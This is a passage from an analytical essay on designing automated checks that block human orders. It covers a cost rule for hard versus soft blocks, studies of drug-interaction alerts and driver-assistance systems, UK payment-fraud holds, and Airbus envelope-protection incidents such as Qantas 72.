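So far the calculation gives the number of mistakes but not how firmly the check should block. For that, the designer has to compare what the mistakes cost. Suppose the check has just blocked an order, and let

- q be the probability that the blocked order is dangerous,
- b the probability that an operator facing a soft block abandons a bad order,
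- s the probability that the operator abandons a good order,
- L the loss if a bad order takes effect, and
- C the loss if a good order does not.

A hard block stops every order it is applied to. This causes no loss if the order is bad and a loss of C if the order is good, so the expected loss is (1 − q)C, where q is the probability that the order is bad.

A soft block can fail in two ways. The operator may push a bad order through, at an expected cost of q(1 − b)L, or may give up a good one, at an expected cost of (1 − q)sC. The hard block costs less if

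(1 − q)C < q(1 − b)L + (1 − q)sC,

and moving the last term to the left gives the rule

**q(1 − b)L > (1 − q)(1 − s)C.**

The left side is the expected loss from bad orders that operators would push through a soft block. The right side is the expected loss from good orders that operators would have carried out if they had been able to override the block.

Suppose operators abandon half of the bad orders and a tenth of the good ones, so that b = 0.5 and s = 0.1. With the single check, a hard block is worth it only if L is more than about 91 times C. With two independent checks that must agree, this threshold falls to about 4.8 times C, and with the shared fault it rises to about 24 times C.

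Changing the single check's soft block to a hard one loses about 91 good orders for each additional dangerous order it prevents. Per 10,000 orders, the hard block stops about 45 good orders and about 0.5 dangerous orders for which operators would have overridden the soft block.

A higher base rate of dangerous orders can have as much effect as a second check. The emergency-department estimate is 20 dangerous orders per 10,000. At that rate, a hard block based on the single check would be justified once L was about 4.5 times C.

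*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) provides real values for q, b and s. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul in 2019 and 2020. They judged only 28 (7.3%) appropriate for the patient. Doctors followed 13 of those 28 and wrongly followed 8 of the other 354. With these values, L would have to exceed about 23 times C to justify replacing the alerts with hard blocks.

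That figure is rough. The alerts were warnings that doctors could pass without responding, so doctors might have abandoned more orders if faced with a soft block. The reviewers took the alerts from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, which probably lowered the share of correct alerts. They also often disagreed at first and settled each case by discussion.

Other operators respond very differently. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. The students disregarded only 8.3% of correct alerts, but they withheld a safe drug after 64.3% of false alerts. With b at about 0.92 and s at about 0.64, a hard block based on the single check in the example would be justified only if L were at least about 217 times C, because the students obeyed correct alerts so often that a hard block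 would stop few more bad orders.

The rule compares hard and soft blocks for the same check. Requiring the second check to agree is a separate decision, because it lets more dangerous orders through. If the block is hard either way, requiring agreement avoids about 47.5 false blocks per 10,000 orders but misses about 0.05 additional dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile unless L is more than about 960 times C. The designer could also impose a hard block when both checks object and a soft one when only the first does. Only about 0.1% of the orders stopped by the first check alone are dangerous, so a hard block would rarely be justified for them.

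For simplicity, the rule leaves out the time an operator takes to confirm an order. If each confirmation takes long enough to matter, the designer should count that time against the soft block.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes a fixed rate of dangerous orders, but operators may change their behaviour because the check exists. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students with no automatic check missed 49.1% of the prescribing errors in their tasks. When a check was present but failed to flag the error, they missed 77.8%. If these rates applied to checks of any quality, a check that flagged fewer than about 41% of errors would leave more of them uncorrected than no check at all. In the tasks where the check failed to flag the error, it also gave a false alert about another drug, which may have distracted the students.

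False blocks can change behaviour in the other direction. Park and colleagues suggest that doctors who see many irrelevant alerts start to override alerts by habit, including the ones that matter. This would make b depend on q. A second check that removes false blocks might therefore also make operators take the remaining soft blocks more seriously, which would make the case for a hard block weaker than the rule indicates.

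A single catch rate also hides the fact that some dangerous orders, such as a normal dose for the wrong patient, look just like good ones. Suppose that a tenth of dangerous orders look so much like good ones that the check stops them at the same rate as good orders, 0.5%. If it catches 99% of the rest, it catches about 89% of dangerous orders overall and misses 11% instead of 1%. A designer who tests the check only on obvious errors, such as an extra zero, would not discover this. A second check helps only if it uses evidence that distinguishes these orders from good ones, such as the patient's diagnosis.

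L and C may also be impossible to express in money. A broker can do it, but a hospital would have to compare one patient's death with delays to 91 others. The rule uses only their ratio, so the people responsible could decide directly how many good orders they would stop to prevent one more dangerous one from taking effect. They would still usually be delaying some patients' care to save a different patient.

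An average value of C can also mislead. Most false blocks in a hospital may last only a minute while someone telephones the pharmacy, but one may withhold a drug from a patient whose heart has stopped. If one false block in 1,000 causes a loss as large as L, then C is at least L ÷ 1,000, even if the others cause no loss. That alone would still satisfy the rule for the single check. But if the proportion were one in 50, L could be at most 50 times C, and the hard block would fail the test.

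## Choosing between a warning, a delay and a refusal

After estimating how often a check will be wrong, a designer has to decide what should happen when an order fails the check. The cost rule compares only a hard block with a soft one, but there are at least seven possible responses, which the table lists in rough order of firmness.

| Response | What happens to the order | Cost if the order is wrong | Cost if the order is right |
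|---|---|---|---|
| Silent record | It takes effect and the machine logs it | The full harm, unless someone reads the log in time to undo it | Almost nothing |
| Warning | It takes effect unless the operator stops | The full harm if the operator misses or disregards the warning | A distraction, and perhaps less attention to the next warning |
| Confirmation | It waits for one more click or keystroke | The full harm if the operator confirms from habit or still believes the order is right | A few seconds |
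| Added effort | It waits until the operator pushes harder, types a reason or completes a form | The full harm if the operator is determined | The effort, or the whole benefit of the order if the operator gives up |
| Timed delay | It waits for a set period | The full harm if nobody discovers the mistake in time | Whatever the wait costs |
| Second person's approval | It waits until someone else agrees | The full harm if the second person shares the mistake or approves without looking | Two people's time, and the wait for the second |
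| Refusal | It does not take effect | None, unless the operator finds another route | Everything the order would have achieved |

The silent record and the warning are not blocks. Confirmation and added effort are soft blocks. A timed delay, a second person's approval and a refusal are hard blocks, although the delay ends by itself.

The ranking can change with the circumstances. A pharmacist who answers the telephone at once delays a doctor less than a ten-minute timer does. If no pharmacist is on duty at night, a rule that requires a pharmacist's approval amounts to a refusal. A three-second delay is trivial for a payment, but the gap a driver wants to move into can close in that time.

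A check that only records the orders it would have stopped protects nobody at the time, but it lets a designer count the good orders among them before allowing the check to block any. Asking for confirmation works best against slips. A doctor who typed 500 milligrams instead of 50 may notice the error when the number appears again, but one who has forgotten the patient's allergy will probably confirm the order.

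Hospitals use the terms differently, which makes their studies harder to compare. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, based on interviews with hospital administrators and prescribers, describes a "hard stop" as an alert that the prescriber must respond to before continuing. A yes-or-no tick box would qualify, although it is only a confirmation. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves the term for a check that either prevents the order or allows it only after significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist. A finding about hard stops may therefore concern any of the last five rows of the table.

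The ten-level scale of automation does not measure how firmly a check resists a human order. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) uses a version with an extra level, 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it is going to do as it acts. The paper places both a steering wheel that becomes heavier and one that will not turn at level 6.5 if the car also gives a warning, and at level 7 if the car acts silently.

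### How drivers responded in simulators

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compares an audible warning, an automatic intervention and no help in a moving-base driving simulator. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Ten students aged 21 to 24, all regular drivers, drove at about 80 km/h on a ring road with two lanes in each direction. Every three seconds a voice asked them to add two single-digit numbers aloud, a task meant to make them less able to anticipate the traffic. A display notified them of a lane closure about 450 metres before they reached it.

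In one situation, the driver's own lane was closed, and a faster car was in the blind spot just as the driver needed to move over. When the driver steered, the driver's car either sounded a warning or cancelled the steering and stayed in its lane (a hard block). In the other situation, the next lane was closed, and a fast car cut in ahead of the driver and braked sharply. The driver's car either gave a warning or braked by itself. Each driver faced each situation twice with each kind of help.

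| Situation | Collisions without help | Collisions with a warning | Collisions with automatic intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves towards a faster car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The drivers judged the warning and the intervention equally effective in both situations, and equally acceptable when another car cut in. In the lane change, they found the hard block significantly less acceptable than the warning. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was better for the lane change and automatic braking was better when another car cut in.

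These figures complicate Inagaki and Sheridan's summary that warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. The ten drivers evidently heeded most of the warnings, since only one of the 20 lane changes with a warning ended in a collision. A warning helps only if the operator obeys it, and young drivers in an experiment may be more obedient than drivers on their way to work. The hard block led to two more collisions than the warning, but with only ten drivers that difference is too small to show that the warning was safer.

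Inagaki and Itoh do not explain how three collisions happened while the car was cancelling the driver's steering. The simulated computer made no errors of judgement, so the block may sometimes have begun too late. Every student drove without help first, so some of the improvement over unaided driving could have come from practice.

Drivers may have been reluctant to accept the hard block for at least two reasons. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people dislike a machine that prohibits what they want to do. The drivers may also not have understood what the car was doing. When another car cuts in and brakes, the driver can see the reason for automatic braking, but a car in the blind spot is invisible, and a steering wheel that stops working may seem faulty. Inagaki and Itoh report that in the project's preliminary experiments, drivers did not always appreciate an intervention if they did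 not understand its intent. The 2007 paper likewise found that drivers accepted interventions as long as these could not surprise them.

Later experiments support the second explanation. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) compared a warning, added steering resistance and a hard block when another car was in the blind spot. The hard block prevented more collisions than the added resistance, and this time drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. Drivers' reluctance to accept a hard block is therefore not fixed, and a better design may reduce it.

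*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) found that warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and that a soft block could lose some of its effect when drivers reasoned wrongly under uncertainty. For example, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen but sees nothing in the mirror may conclude that the road is clear and push harder.

Muslim and Itoh (2021) combined a warning with a refusal in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*. Their car responded once the driver turned the wheel by more than 0.088 radians, or about five degrees, towards a lane with another vehicle nearby. If the front of that vehicle was just visible at the edge of the driver's view, the car sounded a warning and made the wheel heavier. If the vehicle was entirely in the blind spot, the car disconnected the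 steering wheel from the tyres and steered away. The driver received alarms when the car took control and another three seconds before it handed control back.

Forty-two drivers took part in a month-long, four-stage study of a system designed to block unsafe lane changes and allow safe ones. They drove without it in the first stage. Collisions fell as soon as they began to use it, and their trust and understanding grew with further use and training. An experiment that measures acceptance only at the first encounter may therefore underestimate how acceptable a hard block would become. But because the system was designed to allow safe lane changes, the results do not show how drivers would feel after a month of false blocks.

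This design makes the block firmest when the driver has the least information. This is sensible, because an override is useful mainly when the operator may have information that the check lacks. A driver who cannot see the other vehicle has little basis for disputing the sensor's evidence.

The driver may still have a good reason that has nothing to do with the other vehicle. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, an essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, imagines that a tanker full of petrol suddenly brakes just ahead. If the driver cannot stop in time, colliding sideways with a car may be less dangerous than hitting the tanker. A check that examines only the next lane would keep the driver behind the tanker. A designer therefore has to ask, before imposing a hard block, what good reasons an operator could have for an order that looks wrong, and whether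 the check can detect them.

The response can also become firmer in steps. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes a car that first helps the driver see the situation, then gives a warning if the driver's behaviour does not fit it. The car takes control only if the mismatch continues or little time is left. Operators who respond to the warning are not blocked, so fewer of them are blocked wrongly. However, each step takes time, and a driver who is already turning the wheel may have time for only one.

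### A randomised trial of a prescribing block

Researchers can count collisions in a driving simulator without hurting anyone. A similar experiment in a hospital affects real patients, and wrongly blocking an order can harm them in ways a simulator would not show.

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested a firm block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes Strom as calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." It should therefore have been among the strongest candidates for a block.

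The trial ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from 9 August 2006 to 13 February 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the new block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Strom called the block a "nearly hard stop". It held the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs, so by that description it was a soft block that took a lot of effort to override.

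The clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. Clinicians did not reorder the drug in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) with the new block, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual practice.

The university's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial early because four patients in the group with the block had received treatment late. Two had needed the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that leaving other patients without it would be unethical.

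The researchers could not detect this problem with their measure of success. They counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This included doctors who realised that the combination was dangerous and chose another antibiotic, but also doctors who had a good reason for the combination and gave up because the certification was too much trouble. The result counted as a success even if the patient then waited a day for a necessary drug.

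The cost rule's q, b and s (the share of blocked orders that are dangerous, and the shares of dangerous and of good orders that operators abandon) make the problem clearer:

share of orders abandoned = qb + (1 − q)s.

Suppose that 60% of the blocked orders were dangerous. If clinicians abandoned 90% of these and only 8% of the good orders, they would abandon 57.2% overall. The total would be the same if they abandoned 57.2% of each kind. In the first case the block would be excellent at separating good orders from dangerous ones, and in the second it would merely discourage prescribing, but both would score the same on the trial's main measure. To tell them apart, someone has to review the patients' records and judge which orders were right.

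If clinicians facing the block had abandoned orders at the same rate as the other group, they would have abandoned about 26 of 194 instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the block led them to abandon about 85 more orders, or about 21 for each delayed treatment the researchers identified. The researchers may have missed some delays. Whether the block was worthwhile also depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the count of orders doesn't measure.

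It is also unclear how far the trial compares a firm response with a gentle one, because accounts of the comparison group differ. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary by a US government patient-safety service, says this group received a less stringent warning. Penn Medicine says it received the existing pharmacist intervention. If a pharmacist discussed an order with the doctor and agreed that the patient needed both drugs, the order went ahead and counted as a failure. Some of the 128 reordered prescriptions in this group may therefore have been good decisions.

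After the trial, the hospitals abandoned the new block and kept a system in which a pharmacist calls when a doctor orders both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV. Unlike an inconvenient form, a pharmacist can ask why the doctor wants the combination and suggest a replacement, so the patient is less likely to go without treatment.

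### Changed orders and patients' health

Other studies have also found that firmer blocks change more orders. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review, found four studies that compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and the hard stop did better in three. This is to be expected, since a firmer block discourages more orders whether or not they are wrong. Four studies is also a small sample, and not all hospitals define a hard stop the same way.

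There is much less evidence that alerts help patients than that they improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review published in 2025, covers 69 studies of alerts shown to clinicians as they prescribe. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, or 84%. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes (the abstract gives 10), and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter stay in intensive care. One found more infections after surgery, although its researchers considered the rate acceptable.

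The review also shows how the same trial can look like a success or a problem, depending on the measure. It counts Strom's trial among the randomised trials in which an alert had a beneficial effect on prescribing, because clinicians abandoned more orders. The trial appears as one with unintended consequences only in the separate count of patient outcomes. Only three of the 13 randomised trials in the review, including Strom's, reported patient outcomes.

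The quality of the studies adds to the doubt. Only two of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, a precaution that stops researchers from steering people into one group. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes. Infections, and therefore antibiotic prescriptions, vary through the year, so a hospital that introduced an alert in spring could mistake a seasonal fall in prescriptions for an effect of the alert.

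The 84% also combines different tasks. Some of the alerts prompted clinicians to add something, such as naloxone (which reverses an opioid overdose) for a patient taking opioids, which is different from persuading them to abandon an order. Prescribing improved in only five of the ten studies in which the reviewers could isolate alerts about drug interactions. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments in primary care, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts. Alerts meant to stop an action seem to work less reliably than the overall figure suggests.

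*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, similarly rates the evidence that prescribing systems with automated advice reduce medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that they prevent actual injuries from drugs as low. It adds that the net benefit is hard to estimate because researchers usually report benefits and harms in separate studies and settings. For example, a hospital cannot weigh the delays found in one study against the bleeding prevented in another if the patients, drugs and alerts all differ.

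A designer can be fairly confident that a firmer block will change more orders, but not that it will make patients healthier. To find out whether a drug block does, a hospital would need to record, in the same study, the injuries it prevented and how long each patient waited for a treatment that turned out to be necessary.

### Holding an order while someone investigates

Unlike a warning or a refusal, a delay gives someone time to find out whether the order is right before anyone has to decide. This is useful when the check is too unreliable to justify a refusal and the operator is too sure of the order to heed a warning.

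In cases of bank fraud, a warning is often too weak and a blanket refusal too strict. A fraudster pretends to be a builder, a relative or the bank itself, and persuades a customer to send money. The customer is the operator here, and the order passes every procedural check because the right person has entered the right password. A confirmation box adds little, because the customer believes the payment is legitimate. Yet many unusual payments are genuine, so a bank that refused them all would stop people from buying cars and houses.

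In the United Kingdom, banks must normally deliver a customer's payment by the end of the first business day after they receive the order. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let a bank hold a payment within the UK until the end of the fourth business day. To do so, the bank must establish, by the end of the first business day, reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring the payment about. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, and it may hold the payment only for as long as that takes.

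The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the customer can do to help, unless telling them would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes, such as those for a missed credit-card payment. But a customer who loses a house because the deposit came late may suffer a loss far larger than any interest or charge.

These conditions tie the delay to an enquiry. A delay alone helps only if the operator has second thoughts, which a deceived customer may not have while the fraudster is still on the telephone. An enquiry can check the order against independent evidence, for example by finding that the builder's real account number is different.

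How long the enquiry should last depends on how quickly it is likely to find something. Suppose that the bank will release the payment if it finds nothing. Let q be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, h the probability that another day of enquiry would expose the fraud, A the amount, and c what another day's wait costs a genuine customer. Another day is worthwhile if

qhA > (1 − q)c.

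The left side is the expected saving from exposing a fraud, and the right side is the expected cost to a genuine customer. In this invented example, the payment is £5,000, the initial probability of fraud is 30%, and a day's wait costs a genuine customer £20. The first day exposes the most fraud because the bank makes its telephone calls then.

| Day | Probability of fraud at the start | Chance that the day's enquiry exposes a fraud | Expected saving | Expected cost |
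|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | £750 | £14 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 5% | £44 | £16 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 1% | £8 | £17 |

The bank should hold the payment for two days and no longer. The probability of fraud falls each day because an enquiry that finds nothing is weak evidence that the payment is genuine. If the same £5,000 were a deposit and each day's delay cost a genuine customer £2,000, the expected cost on the first day would be £1,400. That exceeds the expected saving of £750, so the bank should not hold the payment at all.

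The bank may still have doubts when the delay ends. In the example, there is then about a one-in-six chance that the payment is fraudulent. On these figures, refusing the payment would cost less than releasing it, unless a refusal would cost a genuine customer more than about £1,000. A delay therefore postpones the choice between allowing and refusing the order, and the bank needs to decide in advance what it will do if the enquiry is inconclusive.

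A useful evaluation of the UK rule would measure how many held payments were genuine, how long each was delayed and what harm the delay caused, as well as how much money banks held and how many payments customers cancelled. Reporting only the amount held or the number of cancellations would repeat the weakness of the Philadelphia trial. Some customers cancel because they realise they have been deceived, and others because the purchase has fallen through.

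### Matching the response to the order

Four facts largely determine the choice: how much harm a wrong order would do, how long a correct one can wait, how often the check's objections are correct, and whether anyone can be reached to lift the block. Time comes first, because an order that must take effect within seconds leaves no room for an enquiry or a second person's approval. The check's reliability then determines how strong a response is justified. If only one in 50 of its objections is correct, refusing the order is hard to defend, but a telephone call may be reasonable.

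The same order can need different responses at different times. If a hospital requires a pharmacist's approval, it has to decide what the software will do when no pharmacist answers. Otherwise the order will stay blocked, and the hospital will have refused it without deciding to.

| Harm from a wrong order | How long a right order can wait | How often the check's objections are correct | Who can lift the block | Suitable response | Example |
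|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any time | Any rate | Nobody needed | Silent record or warning | A costly drug when a cheaper one would do |
| Moderate | Seconds | Often, and the operator would recognise the slip | The operator | Confirmation | A number with an extra zero |
| Large | Not at all | Rarely | Nobody in time | Warning | A drug for a patient whose heart has stopped |
| Large | Seconds | Often, but the operator may see more than the check | The operator | Added effort | A lane change beside a car that is partly in view |
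| Large | Seconds | Almost always, and the operator cannot see the danger | Nobody in time | Refusal while the danger lasts, if the check can also detect an emergency ahead | A lane change towards a car in the blind spot |
| Large | Minutes | Sometimes | A colleague who is always on duty | Second person's approval | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| Large | Minutes | Sometimes | Only the operator | Added effort, with a stated reason | The same prescription when no pharmacist answers |
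| Large | Days | Sometimes, and an enquiry could settle it | Bank staff | Timed delay with an enquiry | A payment to a suspected fraudster |
| Catastrophic | Until the danger has passed | Almost always | Nobody needed, because waiting is safe | Refusal | A signal for a conflicting train route |

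## How aircraft protections have blocked the right action

A refusal is easiest to defend when the check's objections are almost always correct, and the checks in airliners come close to this. They have still blocked correct orders, and investigators can use flight recorders to trace how.

### What the computer limits

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore reduce or block the pilot's order. **Flight envelope protection** is software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude and load, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with a full set of these limits.

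One protection limits the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing's upper surface, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. Vanes on the fuselage measure the angle by turning with the airflow. If the reading passes a threshold, the protection limits how far the pilot can raise the nose and can lower the nose by itself.

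According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*, each stick position selects an angle from this point, and pulling fully back selects the largest angle the computer allows. This is a hard block, whereas Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners let a pilot exceed the limits with extra force. A false activation can block a correct order to climb and, because the Airbus protection also acts by itself, put the aircraft into a descent that nobody ordered.

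When the computers detect certain faults, they switch from their normal rules to a simpler set called alternate law, which drops some of the protections.

### Warsaw, 1993: a poor test for being on the ground

The first case involves a simpler check than stall protection. After touchdown, an A320 slows with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Using the spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could cause a crash, so the software locks both until the aircraft is on the ground.

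No single sensor measures whether an aircraft has landed, so the designers had to infer it from the landing gear. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) lists the conditions they used.

| Device | Condition for it to work once the crew has selected it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
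| Reverse thrust | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculates |

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw from Frankfurt with 70 people on board. The control tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew faster than usual, as their manual instructed. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft landed with a strong tailwind in heavy rain.

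The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work and asked his colleague to help. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to operate only when the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

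The sensors had correctly registered that the conditions were not met. Leyman (1996) reconstructed the reasons in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. He had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, so he knew the design but was not a neutral observer. The aircraft touched down on one side first, apparently following Lufthansa's practice for crosswinds, and it was moving so fast that the wings still carried most of its weight. Leyman estimates that only about 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels at 149 knots, while compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late.

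The spoilers' other condition, wheel speed, was not met either. About three millimetres of water covered the runway, and the lightly loaded tyres slid over it without reaching the required speed. The designers had provided two ways to detect a landing, but the lack of weight on the wheels contributed to the failure of both. The logic was also partly circular, because the spoilers put weight on the wheels, but the software would not deploy them until the wheels were carrying enough weight or turning fast enough.

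Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. If the logic had counted one main landing gear and the nose wheel as proof of landing, as on the later A330 and A340, and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have needed about 2,745 metres and stopped just before the end of the runway. A lower approach speed alone would have reduced the distance to about 2,700 metres. Leyman had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, so margins this small are uncertain. He concluded that singling out one cause was not useful.

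### Bilbao, 2014: two frozen sensors against a working one

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, left Bilbao for Munich with 109 passengers. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the reading from the first angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2° about eight minutes after take-off. A minute later the second stuck at 4.6°. The third sensor still worked, but the computer was designed to reject a reading that differed from the other two. Because the stuck readings were only 0.4° apart, it rejected the correct one.

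At first the stuck readings had no visible effect, because an angle of about four degrees is safe in a climb. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computer lowers its threshold as the Mach number rises. The threshold eventually dropped below the stuck readings. According to the German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot noticed something irregular on the airspeed scale and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend.

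Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and the protection stops. The frozen vanes could not register the change, so the computer kept pushing the nose down against the pilot's input. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet in about a minute, but nobody was hurt. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a summary of the incident, normal stick movements could not stop the protection. The crew ended it by switching off two of the three air data units, which process the sensor readings. This put the flight controls into alternate law, a mode without the protection.

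The crew had no simple switch to turn off the protection. After the aircraft had started to descend, they had to work out that the computer would disable the protection if they cut off enough of its data.

Airbus had encountered a similar weakness in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which then used the logic certified for the A320. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the test. Two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong, and the computer rejected the correct one on the other side. Airbus then redesigned the logic for the A330 and A340. It recognised in its safety assessment that two wrong sources could still make the aircraft dive when it shouldn't, but put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

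That estimate used failure analyses from the manufacturers of the air data units. On the Bilbao flight, ice apparently blocked the sensors, and AeroInside reports that their manufacturer later found no damage or malfunction in any of the three. An estimate based on how often equipment breaks can therefore leave out cases where weather blocks two undamaged sensors at almost the same time.

In an earlier case, in 2008, two angle-of-attack vanes on an A320 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet during a test flight near Perpignan, in southern France. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and had then frozen. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the stall protection. It did not activate because the vanes were stuck at a normal cruising angle, and all seven people on board died. On the flight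 from Bilbao, the same kind of fault made the protection wrongly block the pilots' orders at high speed.

### Qantas 72, 2008: a filter that accepted the second error

When Airbus redesigned the logic after the 1991 test flight, it also changed how the computer handled a brief false reading. The A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. The flight-control computer normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used all three to check for errors.

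If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle of the three readings, the computer used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that sensor for the rest of the flight. Neither a single spike nor a steady drift did any harm. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer accepted the next readings without comparing them or applying its usual limit on how fast the value could change.

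On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send intermittent false values for many measurements, including airspeed and angle of attack, without marking the air data as invalid. The flight control computer filtered out almost all of the false angle-of-attack values. Two minutes after the fault began, two spikes arrived with the one spacing that the filter could not handle, and the aircraft went into its first dive. Airbus reproduced this dive in a simulation.

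| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | Far too high | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Between the spikes | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

The computer treated 26° as an approaching stall and lowered the nose to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but his stick had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could return it to its altitude. A second, weaker dive began less than three minutes after the first, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet.

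The ATSB reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened, and the first dive threw almost everyone who was unbelted against the ceiling.

The aircraft had three primary flight-control computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, so both contained the weakness. After the first dive, the system detected a disagreement between the channels and removed the first computer from control. Three minutes later, a second computer was in control and failed in the same way as the first, as the backup unit on Ariane 5 had.

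The self-checks limited the damage because the faults they recorded put the aircraft into alternate law after the second dive. The designers had also set the protection to act below 500 feet only if a high reading lasted two seconds, and the computer would have rejected a false one after one second. When Airbus simulated a false dive from just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

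During development, Airbus had considered single spikes and steadily drifting readings, but not repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. In its experience, a flight rarely had more than a few spikes. The manufacturer of the air data unit had not identified this type of fault either, and neither reviews nor tests had revealed the problem. Airbus told investigators that testing every combination of inputs to such a complex system was impractical.

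The aircraft still met the certification standard. The ATSB found only this one case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and certification guidance allowed an effect of this severity up to about once in 10 million hours. The overall rate of false activations could therefore be low even though the filter would fail every time it received a particular pattern.

### Recognising and correcting the three failures

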